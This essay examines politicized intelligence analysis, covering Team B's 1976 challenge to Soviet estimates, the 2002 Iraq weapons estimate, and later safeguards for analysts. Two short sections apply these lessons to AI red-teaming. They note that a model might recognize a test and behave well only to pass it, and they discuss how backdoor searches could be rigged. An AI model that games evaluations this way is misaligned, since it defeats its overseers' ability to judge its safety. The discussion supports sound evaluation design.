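In 1976 the US government invited outside experts to challenge the CIA's view of Soviet nuclear forces. Officials called the method competitive analysis, in which two teams study the same evidence separately and then argue about what it means. It is a kind of red-teaming that tests a judgment instead of a machine, and it can catch errors that like-minded colleagues overlook. But officials chose the members of the best-known group of challengers, usually called Team B, from people who already thought the CIA was wrong.

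### The estimates and their errors

Team B challenged the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet strategic forces, which came out every year in time for the new defense budget. An NIE is a formal joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies. In 1976, the CIA worked on NIEs with the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the armed services and others. The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, then issued them, and an agency that disagreed could record a dissent.

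Critics had good reason to distrust the estimates of Soviet forces. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, reports that President Richard Nixon complained in 1969 that forecasts had significantly underestimated Soviet weapons deployments for four years. In the 1960s the estimators had judged that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many long-range missiles as the United States, which settled on about 1,000. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, gives archive figures showing that the Soviet Union had 1,254 land-based ones by 1970, not counting its oldest types.

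The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal review drafted in February 1977, conceded that estimators had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as American leaders did and would be satisfied with rough equality. Intelligence officers call this mistake mirror-imaging. The reviewers blamed shallow analysis and found no sign that political pressure had caused the bad forecasts.

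The critics also cited the CIA's new estimate of Soviet military spending, which was weaker evidence. The CIA had recently raised the estimate from 6–8 percent of the economy to 11–13 percent, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told President Gerald Ford in May 1976 that the new figure made no difference to Soviet strength. The CIA had underestimated what the Soviets spent and overestimated how efficiently they spent it.

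### How officials set up the contest

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, proposed a competitive analysis to President Ford in August 1975. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, was more willing. In May 1976, when an aide asked permission to send the board a draft of the ground rules, Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on the note, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

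Three outside panels received the same data as the official team. One studied Soviet air defenses, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to that panel alone.

Accounts differ on who chose Team B's members. In *Team B*, his defense of the exercise, Pipes (1986) writes that he took two names from a CIA list and proposed nine more, seven of whom the agency accepted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* that members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the panels. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes hoped to recruit the arms control expert Paul Nitze, which supports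 his account in at least one case.

Team B's own report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

The panel also had a one-sided task, which was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimators thought. Nobody asked a fourth panel to consider whether the estimators had overstated those aims. Pipes asked CIA officials whether his group should act as judges or advocates, and they told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate. An advocate's case is useful when a judge also hears the other side, but the advisory board that had asked for the contest already believed that the estimates were too mild.

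The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on November 5. The CIA sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to debate generals, senior officials and professors. Pipes recalls that one analyst could not answer a question and sat with his mouth open. This mismatch made the debate partly a test of rank and confidence, and the Senate committee later criticized the CIA for it.

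Pipes believed he had won because the estimate he heard the official team present on December 2 agreed, in his view, with his panel on every essential point. Howard Stoertz, who ran the official team, replied in a letter to the magazine *Commentary* that the estimates had been growing more pessimistic for years because the Soviet buildup continued. His team had accepted some of the panels' points and rejected others. The Senate committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

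### What the panel predicted

Team B wrote that the Soviet Union would probably produce "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235 in 1984, according to a 2003 *Newsweek* column by Fareed Zakaria.

The number mattered because the panel used it to infer what the bomber was for. Many CIA analysts thought the Backfire's main targets were in Europe and China. Team B acknowledged the evidence for this, including the short training flights and the lack of a large fleet of refueling tankers. But it argued that so many Backfires, together with a smaller new attack aircraft, would be more than the Soviets needed for nearby targets, so some were probably meant for the United States. That argument is much weaker with fewer than half as many Backfires.

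The panel also expected work on the SS-16, a mobile long-range missile, to "continue apace", with several warheads per missile and better accuracy. Podvig lists the missile, under its Soviet name Temp-2S, among the systems the Soviets never deployed.

Team B's largest claim was that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were building the forces to do it. Podvig gives evidence against this. Soviet officers involved in the planning said after the Cold War that their country had not sought the ability to win by striking first. Around 1970, its leaders had chosen to put new missiles in hardened silos so that enough would survive an attack to strike back.

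Still, Team B was right that the estimates made a bad assumption about Soviet doctrine. Soviet military journals did discuss how to win a nuclear war, and the internal CIA review accepted that Soviet planners had rejected the American idea of relying on mutual destruction. But the review also found that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented".

### The submarine detector that nobody had seen

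American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviets could not find them. The U.S. Department of State's declassified 1972 *National Intelligence Estimate* reported no evidence that the Soviets would be able to counter Western missile submarines within ten years. The 1975 estimate reached a similar conclusion.

Team B objected that Soviet scientists had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, for example by their wakes or magnetic fields. It knew of no working system. Given the spending, the panel found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some detectors. In effect, it reasoned as follows:

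1. If analysts see a working detector, the Soviets have one.
2. If analysts see no detector despite years of Soviet spending, the Soviets may well be hiding one.
3. Both observations therefore support the belief that the Soviets have a detector.

If any observation would count as support for a belief, no observation can test it. When a search finds no Soviet detector, one is less likely to exist if the search had some chance of spotting it, but the odds are unchanged if the Soviets could hide it perfectly. The same reasoning applies when a search for a flaw in an AI model finds nothing.

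Better concealment makes a lack of evidence less informative, but cannot make it evidence that the Soviets had a detector. Seeing nothing would suggest a detector only if analysts were more likely to see nothing when the Soviets had one than when they did not, and Team B gave no reason to expect this. Heavy spending might justify a higher initial estimate of the chance that a detector existed, but analysts would also see nothing if the spending had failed to produce one.

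Team B presented the hidden detector only as a possibility. It was right that "no evidence" means little if few people have looked, and that the estimators were too confident in a ten-year forecast about technology they barely understood. It called for a new review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", though nobody had applied that standard to Team B. No public evidence has since emerged that the Soviets could find American missile submarines across the open ocean.

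Pipes used similar reasoning about Soviet intentions. He had treated boasts in Soviet military journals as evidence that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. When Stoertz argued that Soviet behavior since 1977 gave reason to doubt this, Pipes replied that the boasts had faded largely because publicity about Team B had taught Soviet leaders to hide their views. He also cited the continuing missile buildup, which was better evidence because the Soviets could have stopped it.

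### Better manners, but not better numbers

The Senate committee found the two technical panels the most rewarding part of the experiment. They worked with the official analysts, and both sides made concessions. Their narrow questions probably helped. Pipes recalls that the CIA had little trouble staffing them, while his own panel also needed people with political judgment.

But a constructive discussion can still produce a wrong answer. Experts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target in which half of its warheads would land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile. Podvig compares American estimates with Soviet documents:

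| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with separately aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | 470 meters, changed to about 400 after 1976 | 650–700 meters |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 meters | 350–430 meters |

The original estimate of 470 meters already made the first missiles look too accurate. After the outside experts challenged it, the agencies moved further from the truth. To see how much this matters, suppose a warhead must land within 300 meters of an American missile silo to destroy it. If half the warheads land within a radius *c*, the standard formula for the chance of a hit is

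1 − (1/2)^((300/*c*)²).

This gives 25 percent for the original estimate, 32 percent for the revised one and about 12 percent for a missile with a true figure of 700 meters. Podvig considers the revision minor in itself. The agencies made a more damaging mistake soon afterward, when they apparently mistook the improved versions for a more advanced generation that they had not expected until the 1980s. He calculates that in 1991 Soviet missiles could barely match the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier.

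### The Senate's criticism and the defense

The Senate committee approved of outside review but concluded that the makeup of Pipes's panel had "predetermined" the result. It wanted future panels to include a broad range of experts, and warned against narrow preconceptions "of whatever kind". It also criticized leaks to the press, which had given the public a garbled and one-sided account.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimators, since Team B's job was to explain why past estimates had been misleading. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was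 right about the Soviet Union.

Moynihan's argument justifies using known critics to look for mistakes, because a red team that shares the official assumptions will find few, but it does not justify relying on those critics' own forecasts without letting anyone challenge them. Wallop's standard is also fair, but Team B does poorly by it. Officials had to decide how far to trust the panel in January 1977, decades before Podvig's figures became available, and the way its members had been chosen was some of the best evidence they had.

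Pipes denied that his panel had reached its conclusions in advance. He described heated arguments among its members and noted that Bush had approved every member. He also accused the Senate committee of bias, writing that a recently retired CIA officer had drafted its report. If so, the committee had picked an investigator with a stake in the answer, much as officials had done with Team B. But the committee let Pipes and two colleagues read a draft, and it made revisions after they objected.

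The episode still divides opinion. *Breaking the ONE* (2022) notes that scholars usually present it as politicization and as the Ford administration's attempt to appease opponents of arms talks with Moscow, but places it in a dispute, dating back to 1960, over how to produce National Intelligence Estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report with an introduction arguing that some of the faults Team B found persist.

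The members of Team B may well have believed everything they wrote. Officials did not need to tell them what to conclude, because they had chosen people whose conclusions they could predict. Rovner makes the same point about leaders who appoint like-minded intelligence chiefs.

### Choosing an AI red team

An official could steer an AI red team in the same way. Suppose a minister wants to ban a foreign company's model. The testing agency hires specialists who have already publicly claimed that it has a backdoor, and asks them whether a good case can be made that it does. When they find nothing, they report that the backdoor must be well hidden. A minister who wants to protect a domestic company could instead hire admirers of its model, ask them whether a good case can be made that it is safe, and let them dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic.

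Both agencies could truthfully say that independent experts had tested the model adversarially. But adversarial testing does not correct bias if officials choose the team's members, question and standard of proof to get a particular answer. A later law calling on US intelligence agencies to use alternative analysis did not remove this problem, because someone still has to choose the analysts.

The submarine error is especially tempting in tests for loss of control. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only to pass it, so good behavior may be only weak evidence that the model is safe, but it is not evidence that the model is deceptive. Testers who suspect deception should decide before the test which results would make them less suspicious, and if no result would, they need a different test.

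If an agency keeps the AI model and a full record of the attacks, a second team with different views can repeat the testing within days. The analysts of 1976 lacked this advantage because they could not inspect a Soviet missile or order another test flight.

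## Iraq, 2002: pressure through the questions asked

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They were wrong. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Two official inquiries looked for analysts whom officials had forced to change a judgment and found none. Unlike the officials behind Team B, who had brought in new experts, President George W. Bush's administration mostly relied on the usual analysts, but it chose which questions to keep asking them.

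### An estimate in three weeks

Four Democratic senators, not the administration, requested the estimate in letters dated September 9 to 17, while Congress was debating whether to authorize a war. Such estimates normally take months, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* reports that the agencies finished this one on October 1, about three weeks after the first letter.

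Warner suspects that critics wanted the document to help them argue against the war. He notes that the agencies had written a similar assessment in December 2000, and that twelve earlier papers formed the core of the new one. He may be right about the motive, but the senators also had good reason to ask what the agencies thought. As Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out, Vice President Dick Cheney had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones.

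The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), which the White House declassified the following year, include these:

- Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents.
- All the main parts of its biological weapons program were active, and most were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War.
- It would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.
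- It was developing a drone, probably to spread biological agents.

Three agencies dissented on particular points. Air Force intelligence thought the drone was mainly for reconnaissance. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program but doubted that its purchase of aluminum tubes, the best-known piece of evidence, was part of that effort. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) doubted both claims.

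The haste limited debate and dissent. An Energy Department analyst told the committee that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". An INR analyst who disagreed about the drone never joined the Air Force's dissent and blamed the speed of the process. But the committee concluded that more time would have corrected only minor inaccuracies, and many analysts agreed.

### The aluminum tubes

A country can make fuel for a nuclear bomb with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed in cylinders called rotors to separate out the type of uranium a bomb needs. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminum alloy, 7075-T6. The UN had banned Iraq from importing these tubes because engineers could make them into rotors.

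The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces the argument that followed. On April 10, 2001, the CIA reported that the tubes had little use except in enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear experts, replied the next day that they were more likely for something else. Within a month it had found that they matched tubes Iraq had long used as the bodies of 81-millimeter rockets. International inspectors had found more than 66,000 of those tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996.

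The CIA's case relied heavily on a resemblance to a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The committee's figures allow a comparison:

| | Tubes Iraq wanted in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm |
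| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |

Only the inside diameter is close to that of Zippe's tubes. The estimate included a version of the CIA's chart, which listed the walls of Zippe's tubes as 2.8 millimeters thick and left out the rocket tubes. Zippe told Energy Department analysts that his walls were never thicker than 1 millimeter.

The CIA also argued that Iraq was demanding more precision than rockets need and paying too much for the tubes. Pentagon rocket engineers agreed that the precision was excessive, but said that inexperienced engineers often ask for more than they need. Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, while an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for similar ones.

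Outside review failed because the CIA controlled what the reviewers saw. On September 16, 2002, it gave a team of contractors a stack of its own material. The next day they delivered a report supporting the CIA, without consulting the Energy Department. In January 2003 the CIA reported that a tube had spun for two hours at 90,000 revolutions per minute, the speed a centrifuge would need. A corrected report in May, after the invasion, showed that there had been 31 tests. Only one tube had run at that speed without apparent damage, and it ran for 65 minutes. A working centrifuge has to run for years. When the committee asked why the CIA had not involved the Energy Department, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

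Pressure for war is a poor explanation for how this mistake began, because the CIA reached its view five months before September 11, 2001, and more than a year before the administration publicly argued for an invasion. The analyst seems to have been attached to his theory. Secrecy then protected the theory, because the CIA sent most of its later reports on the tubes only to senior policymakers, and analysts elsewhere could not read them. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002.

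### What the public read

In the classified estimate, "most agencies" considered the tubes compelling evidence of a nuclear program. That majority included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not analyze evidence from all sources. The four that do were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) holding the majority view and the Energy Department and INR disagreeing.

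Three days after finishing the estimate, the agencies released an unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). It attributed the centrifuge theory to "most intelligence specialists" and the rocket theory to "some", without mentioning that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts. Officials told the committee that revealing the split might have given Iraq a plausible cover story. But Iraq had already declared its rocket tubes to inspectors, so it could already offer that explanation.

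The public paper also left out many of the estimate's hedges. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the missing words. The public paper dropped "we judge" and "we assess", which made opinions read as facts. It also dropped an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, was in charge of the paper. He told the committee that he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry. That may explain why the paper dropped "we judge", but the agencies could have admitted how little they knew without using "we". A similar paper from 1998 had expressed doubt with words such as "probably". Pillar has since said that he regrets his part in the 2002 paper.

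Another omission mattered more to the vote on war. Senator Carl Levin had asked how likely Saddam Hussein was to use his weapons, a question the administration had not asked. The agencies answered that Iraq seemed for now to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. An invasion could therefore bring about the danger it was meant to prevent. The public paper left out this finding, the least helpful to the administration, and Tenet released part of it only after Democratic senators insisted.

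### Which questions came back

Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003. Analysts who briefed him on weapons said he asked probing questions but did not try to lead them. Questioning about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda was more persistent. Officials repeatedly told analysts to search old reports again for connections they might have missed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

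The CIA's ombudsman for complaints about politicization looked into a June 2002 paper on these links. He spoke to about 24 people. About half a dozen mentioned "pressure" from the administration, and several others implied it. But they all said no when he asked whether anyone had pushed them toward conclusions they were uncomfortable with. Some thought the repeated questions wasted time, while others said the questions had led them to information they had overlooked. CIA staff who delivered the analysts' work to policymakers found the first answers "reflexive, pat and inadequate".

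Repeated questions therefore don't prove bad faith. Comparing the questions officials repeated with those they never asked is more revealing. Pillar wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. In January 2003 his office produced two on its own initiative, one on Iraq after Saddam and the other on the war's regional effects. Analysts warned that Iraq was deeply divided, that its factions might fight one another unless an occupying force stopped them, and that al-Qaeda would probably exploit the war. These forecasts held up far better than the weapons estimate but had little visible effect on policy.

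The agencies passed the fourth test of an agenda because their staff could raise a risk that nobody had asked about, although no official had to respond to the warning.

### The analysis inside the Pentagon

Some officials also produced their own answers. Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, had a small staff review intelligence on terrorist groups and their sponsors. One member, on loan from the DIA, wrote that the CIA's June 2002 paper contained excellent evidence but that its interpretation "ought to be ignored".

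That summer Pentagon staff prepared a briefing in which they claimed "more than a decade of numerous contacts" between Iraq and al-Qaeda, including an alleged meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. In one slide, they accused the agencies of demanding courtroom standards of proof and underestimating how well the two hid their relationship. The second complaint resembles Team B's argument about the submarine detector, because both treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

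Feith's staff gave the briefing three times:

1. In early August they showed it to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who was impressed.
2. On August 15 they showed it to Tenet without the slide criticizing the agencies. He "didn't think much of it", but he delayed a CIA paper on Iraq and terrorism so that they could discuss it with his analysts.
3. On September 16, days before that paper came out, they showed it to the deputy national security adviser and Cheney's chief of staff. The critical slide was back. Tenet did not learn of this meeting until March 2004.

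The meeting with the analysts took place on August 20. Everyone the committee interviewed about it said that Feith's staff had followed the normal rules and that the paper's judgments had not changed. Three Democratic senators on the committee, John D. Rockefeller IV, Levin and Richard Durbin, still called the episode clear evidence of politicization, because policy officials had delayed an intelligence paper and tried to reshape it.

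The Pentagon's Inspector General reported in February 2007 that Feith's office had done nothing illegal or unauthorized. But he found its conduct "inappropriate" because it had given senior officials intelligence assessments without clearly showing where they departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that policy officials should be free to challenge the CIA. They should be, and the August meetings gave the analysts a chance to answer. They had no such chance at the White House briefing, where Feith's staff attacked the agencies' methods, a criticism they had kept from Tenet.

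### Did pressure change the estimate?

The Senate committee's 2004 report found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman also found that no analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure, but added that the climate had not encouraged doubts about the conventional wisdom. Pillar and Rovner think political pressure works without orders, but Jervis argued that the errors can largely be explained without such pressure.

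| Account | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | Interviews with more than 200 people and over 30,000 pages of documents | The White House withheld the president's daily briefings, and Tenet refused to hand over drafts. |
| Robb–Silberman commission, 2005 | Interviews and documents, including some daily briefings | It had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. |
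| Pillar | His own experience of the work | He took part in the events and had a reputation to defend. |
| Rovner | The order of public statements and estimates, and comparison with other cases | Timing alone cannot show why a judgment changed. |
| Jervis | Earlier estimates, and the views of foreign intelligence services | Influence could still have removed doubts from a sincere belief. |

The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, publicly invited analysts to report pressure at least seven times. Analysts' denials are good evidence against open threats but weaker evidence against subtle influence. Pillar observes that admitting to politicized work can feel like admitting to a lack of integrity. But this argument can explain away any denial, so it needs support from evidence other than analysts' own accounts.

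The best support of this kind is the change in the agencies' estimates. Until 2002 they had consistently written that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear program and that it might have biological weapons. In October 2002 they wrote that it had restarted the program and had biological weapons. In a statement, the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign policy institute, asked how else one could explain changes that all described a more dire threat. The institute's January 2004 study, excerpted in its *Intelligence Failures* (2004), concluded more cautiously that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

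There are other explanations. The agencies had grown more worried about biological weapons since 2000 because of an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story later proved false. After September 11, analysts feared missing another threat, and the committee concluded that this fear had made their work on terrorism "bold and assertive". Jervis also pointed out that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war believed Iraq possessed banned weapons.

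Jervis's best evidence is that the agencies did not give in over Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaeda, the subject on which officials had pushed hardest. If pressure had caused the errors, the worst ones should have been on that subject. Pillar counters that an intelligence service can resist policymakers only so often, and that the disputes over al-Qaeda left analysts less willing to raise doubts about weapons. That is plausible but hard to test. On balance, Jervis better explains why the agencies believed Iraq had the weapons, and Pillar better explains why so few people questioned that belief as war approached.

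### From findings to speeches

The committee's 2004 inquiry left much of the political steering unexamined because it postponed work on officials' public statements, the forecasts for postwar Iraq, and part of the review of Feith's office. The committee published its report on the statements in June 2008, more than five years after the invasion.

The committee found that officials' statements about chemical and biological weapons generally matched the intelligence, which was itself wrong. Their statements about the nuclear program also had support in the estimate, but left out the disagreement among the agencies. The gap between the statements and the intelligence was widest on terrorism. Bush and Cheney had suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners and that Saddam was ready to give terrorists his weapons, and the intelligence supported neither claim. Officials' confident statements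 about postwar Iraq did not reflect the analysts' warnings.

Rockefeller, by then the chairman, concluded that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Two Republicans voted for the report. Others on the committee objected that it ignored Democrats who had made similar claims before the war. That is a fair complaint about who was blamed, but the speeches still didn't match the findings.

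### What to ask AI testers

An inquiry into an AI testing body could ask every tester whether an official had ordered a change to a finding. All of them might truthfully say no even if the testing agenda was badly skewed.

Suppose a ministry asks for twelve searches for a backdoor in a foreign company's model and none in a domestic one. Neither model has a backdoor, but each search has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the searches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. Suppose one search raises an alarm. The testers report it along with the eleven searches that found nothing, but the minister announces only the alarm.

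Because nobody has altered a finding, investigators trying to detect the distortion would need to know who requested each test, how often officials asked again after a negative result, and which of the testers' own proposals officials rejected or ignored.

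## The rules made to protect intelligence analysts, and how they held

After the intelligence failures over September 11 and Iraq, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. It created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to coordinate the intelligence agencies, which now number 18, and required the director to keep their analysis objective. But the president appoints the director and can dismiss them at any time, so the official who is supposed to shield analysts from political pressure is also one of the people most likely to pass it on.

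### What the 2004 Act requires

Section 1017 requires the director to have agencies conduct alternative analysis where appropriate. This analysis, also called "red-team analysis" in the Act, means building a serious case for an explanation other than the favored one. As with Team B, officials choose the challengers, and the Act does not require them to pick people with a range of views.

Under section 1019, the director must name a person or office to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective and independent of political considerations. *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, the current text in the US Code, bars this reviewer from helping to write the reports. The reviewer must regularly examine the agencies' work on a chosen subject and check whether they described the reliability of their sources, expressed doubt properly, separated evidence from assumptions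 and considered alternatives. The reviewer "may" then recommend improvements, but no agency has to adopt them.

Congress no longer requires regular updates on these reviews. At first, the director had to send the intelligence committees a written report each year on every review and its findings. Congress replaced the report with a briefing in 2019, then repealed the briefing requirement in December 2025, according to the notes to the US Code.

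The director must, under section 1020, choose someone in the director's office whom analysts can approach about bias, politicization or poor methods. This ombudsman can advise, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. The Act gives the ombudsman no fixed term and no power to order a correction, and nobody has to publish an inquiry's findings. The section mentions only analysts in the director's office, but in practice the ombudsman has also taken cases from other agencies.

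### Directive 203 and recorded dissents

In 2007 the director's office turned the Act's general language into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it revised in 2015. Zulauf (2021) lists the directive's five standards in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and sound in its methods, which the profession calls "tradecraft". Independence means that analysts may not shape an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy.

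The tradecraft standards are more specific. Among other things, analysts must:

- describe how good and how credible their sources are;
- state how uncertain a judgment is and why;
- separate the evidence from their own assumptions;
- consider alternative explanations;
- say whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports, and explain the change.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "almost certainly" (95 to 99 percent). Rules like these make it harder to change a conclusion quietly. If a political appointee wants "unlikely" to become "likely", someone has to raise the stated probability and give a reason that colleagues can check.

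Curlee writes that the current directive gave more protection to agencies that record a dissent from a joint assessment. Later investigators can find a recorded dissent, but neither the dissenters nor the analysts who wrote the main judgment can make officials publish or heed what they write. Pielke quotes Robert Hutchings, who chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2003 to 2005, on the council's warnings that the insurgency in Iraq was growing and that the American occupation was the cause. Hutchings recalled that no one on the policy side wanted to consider them.

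Curlee considers the directive's largest gap to be that it binds analysts but not leaders who suppress their work. The director can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

Since 2022, analysts have had to take yearly training in the directive, and the director has had to report to Congress each year on complaints to the agencies' ombudsmen. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the director to also list every intelligence report that drew a complaint to the director's ombudsman. The training and reporting rules expire in December 2027.

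| Safeguard | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative analysis | The director must make sure that agencies do it where appropriate. | Officials need not pick independent challengers or accept their conclusions. |
| Reviewer for analytic integrity | The reviewer must examine finished work and survey staff every year. | Agencies need not correct anything. |
| Ombudsman | The director must appoint one. | The director need not act on the findings or keep the ombudsman in the job. |
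| Directive 203 | Analysts must show their sources, doubts and changes of mind. | Leaders need not release the result. |
| Recorded dissent | Readers of the full text can see who disagreed. | Officials need not mention the dissent in public. |
| Reports to Congress | Committees receive a yearly list of disputed reports. | Analysts need not complain, and Congress need not respond. |

Ending the briefings and adding the list made Congress more dependent on complaints, which can mislead. Suppose officials interfere with 40 reports in one year, and analysts complain about half of them. The next year, officials interfere with 80 reports and fire several people who objected, so analysts complain about only one in eight. Congress sees complaints fall from 20 to 10 while interference doubles. The reviewer's own checks could have revealed the increase because they do not depend on analysts being willing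 to complain.

### The ombudsman's report of January 2021

Barry Zulauf was the ombudsman from 2018 to 2021. In late 2020 analysts complained about how the agencies were handling Russian and Chinese threats to that year's election. They had gone to their managers first, but almost all the analysts told Zulauf that this had not helped. The ombudsmen of three agencies then brought the matter to him. He and his deputy, Christie Rapetti, read the published analysis, interviewed analysts and senior leaders, and compared officials' public statements with the written record.

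Zulauf sent his findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee on January 6, 2021. On Russia, he found that officials in the director's office had misrepresented the agencies' assessments, and that leaders had delayed or altered analysis for political reasons. On China, he found that analysts seemed reluctant to call Beijing's actions interference or to see their work go forward, because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies and did not want to help justify them. He considered this a breach of the duty to stay independent of politics, too. Analysts had also judged the two countries by different standards, which made comparisons unreliable.

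Zulauf wrote that pressure from political leaders had sometimes produced what might look like bias without anyone intending to politicize the work. But he also documented deliberate acts that politicized it, whatever the intent behind them.

Before sending the report, Zulauf and Rapetti told the director, John Ratcliffe, that he and other leaders had broken the law and the agencies' directives. Zulauf carried a signed resignation letter in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead let the report go to Congress unchanged. The next director, Avril Haines, accepted its findings, and her office added lessons on politicization to its training for new analysts.

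The ombudsman process worked here, but under favorable conditions. Ratcliffe had two weeks left in office, so he had little to gain from a public fight. Nothing in the Act would have stopped a director with three years left from replacing Zulauf before he finished the report. Ratcliffe also agreed with part of the report, and argued in a letter the next day that analysts had played down China's influence. The findings came two months after the election, too late to correct what voters had heard. The story of the confrontation comes from Zulauf himself.

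### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, his administration asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, whether Venezuela's government had directed the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, then on the White House's National Security Council staff, sent the request. She writes that Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, had supplied the question, and that it nearly matched the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. That law lets a president detain and deport citizens of a country whose government is invading or at war with the United States.

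Officials may legitimately ask a question because a policy depends on the answer, but trouble arose here when they disliked the answer. In February the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the new director, told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. Curlee identifies him as Joe Kent and says he pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment.

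The council finished a new version in early April that softened some of the language but kept the judgment. It also recorded a partial disagreement by the FBI, whose analysts accepted that the Venezuelan government was not directing the gang but thought some of its officials had helped gang members migrate.

The public learned of the February version through a leak in late March, and the government released the April version in early May under the Freedom of Information Act. Within days Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. She had already called the leak a "politicization of intelligence" and said her office fully supported the administration's position. Her deputy chief of staff described the two as "Biden holdovers" removed for politicizing intelligence.

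Leaking a classified assessment to embarrass a president would be political, but on this evidence the dismissals look more like retaliation than a correction of bias. Kent's request, as Just Security quotes it, was about how opponents might use the document, not about any error in it. The officials' account does not identify any sentence distorted by bias. The dismissals came right after the judgment became public, and by then its authors had already softened the wording and declined to go further.

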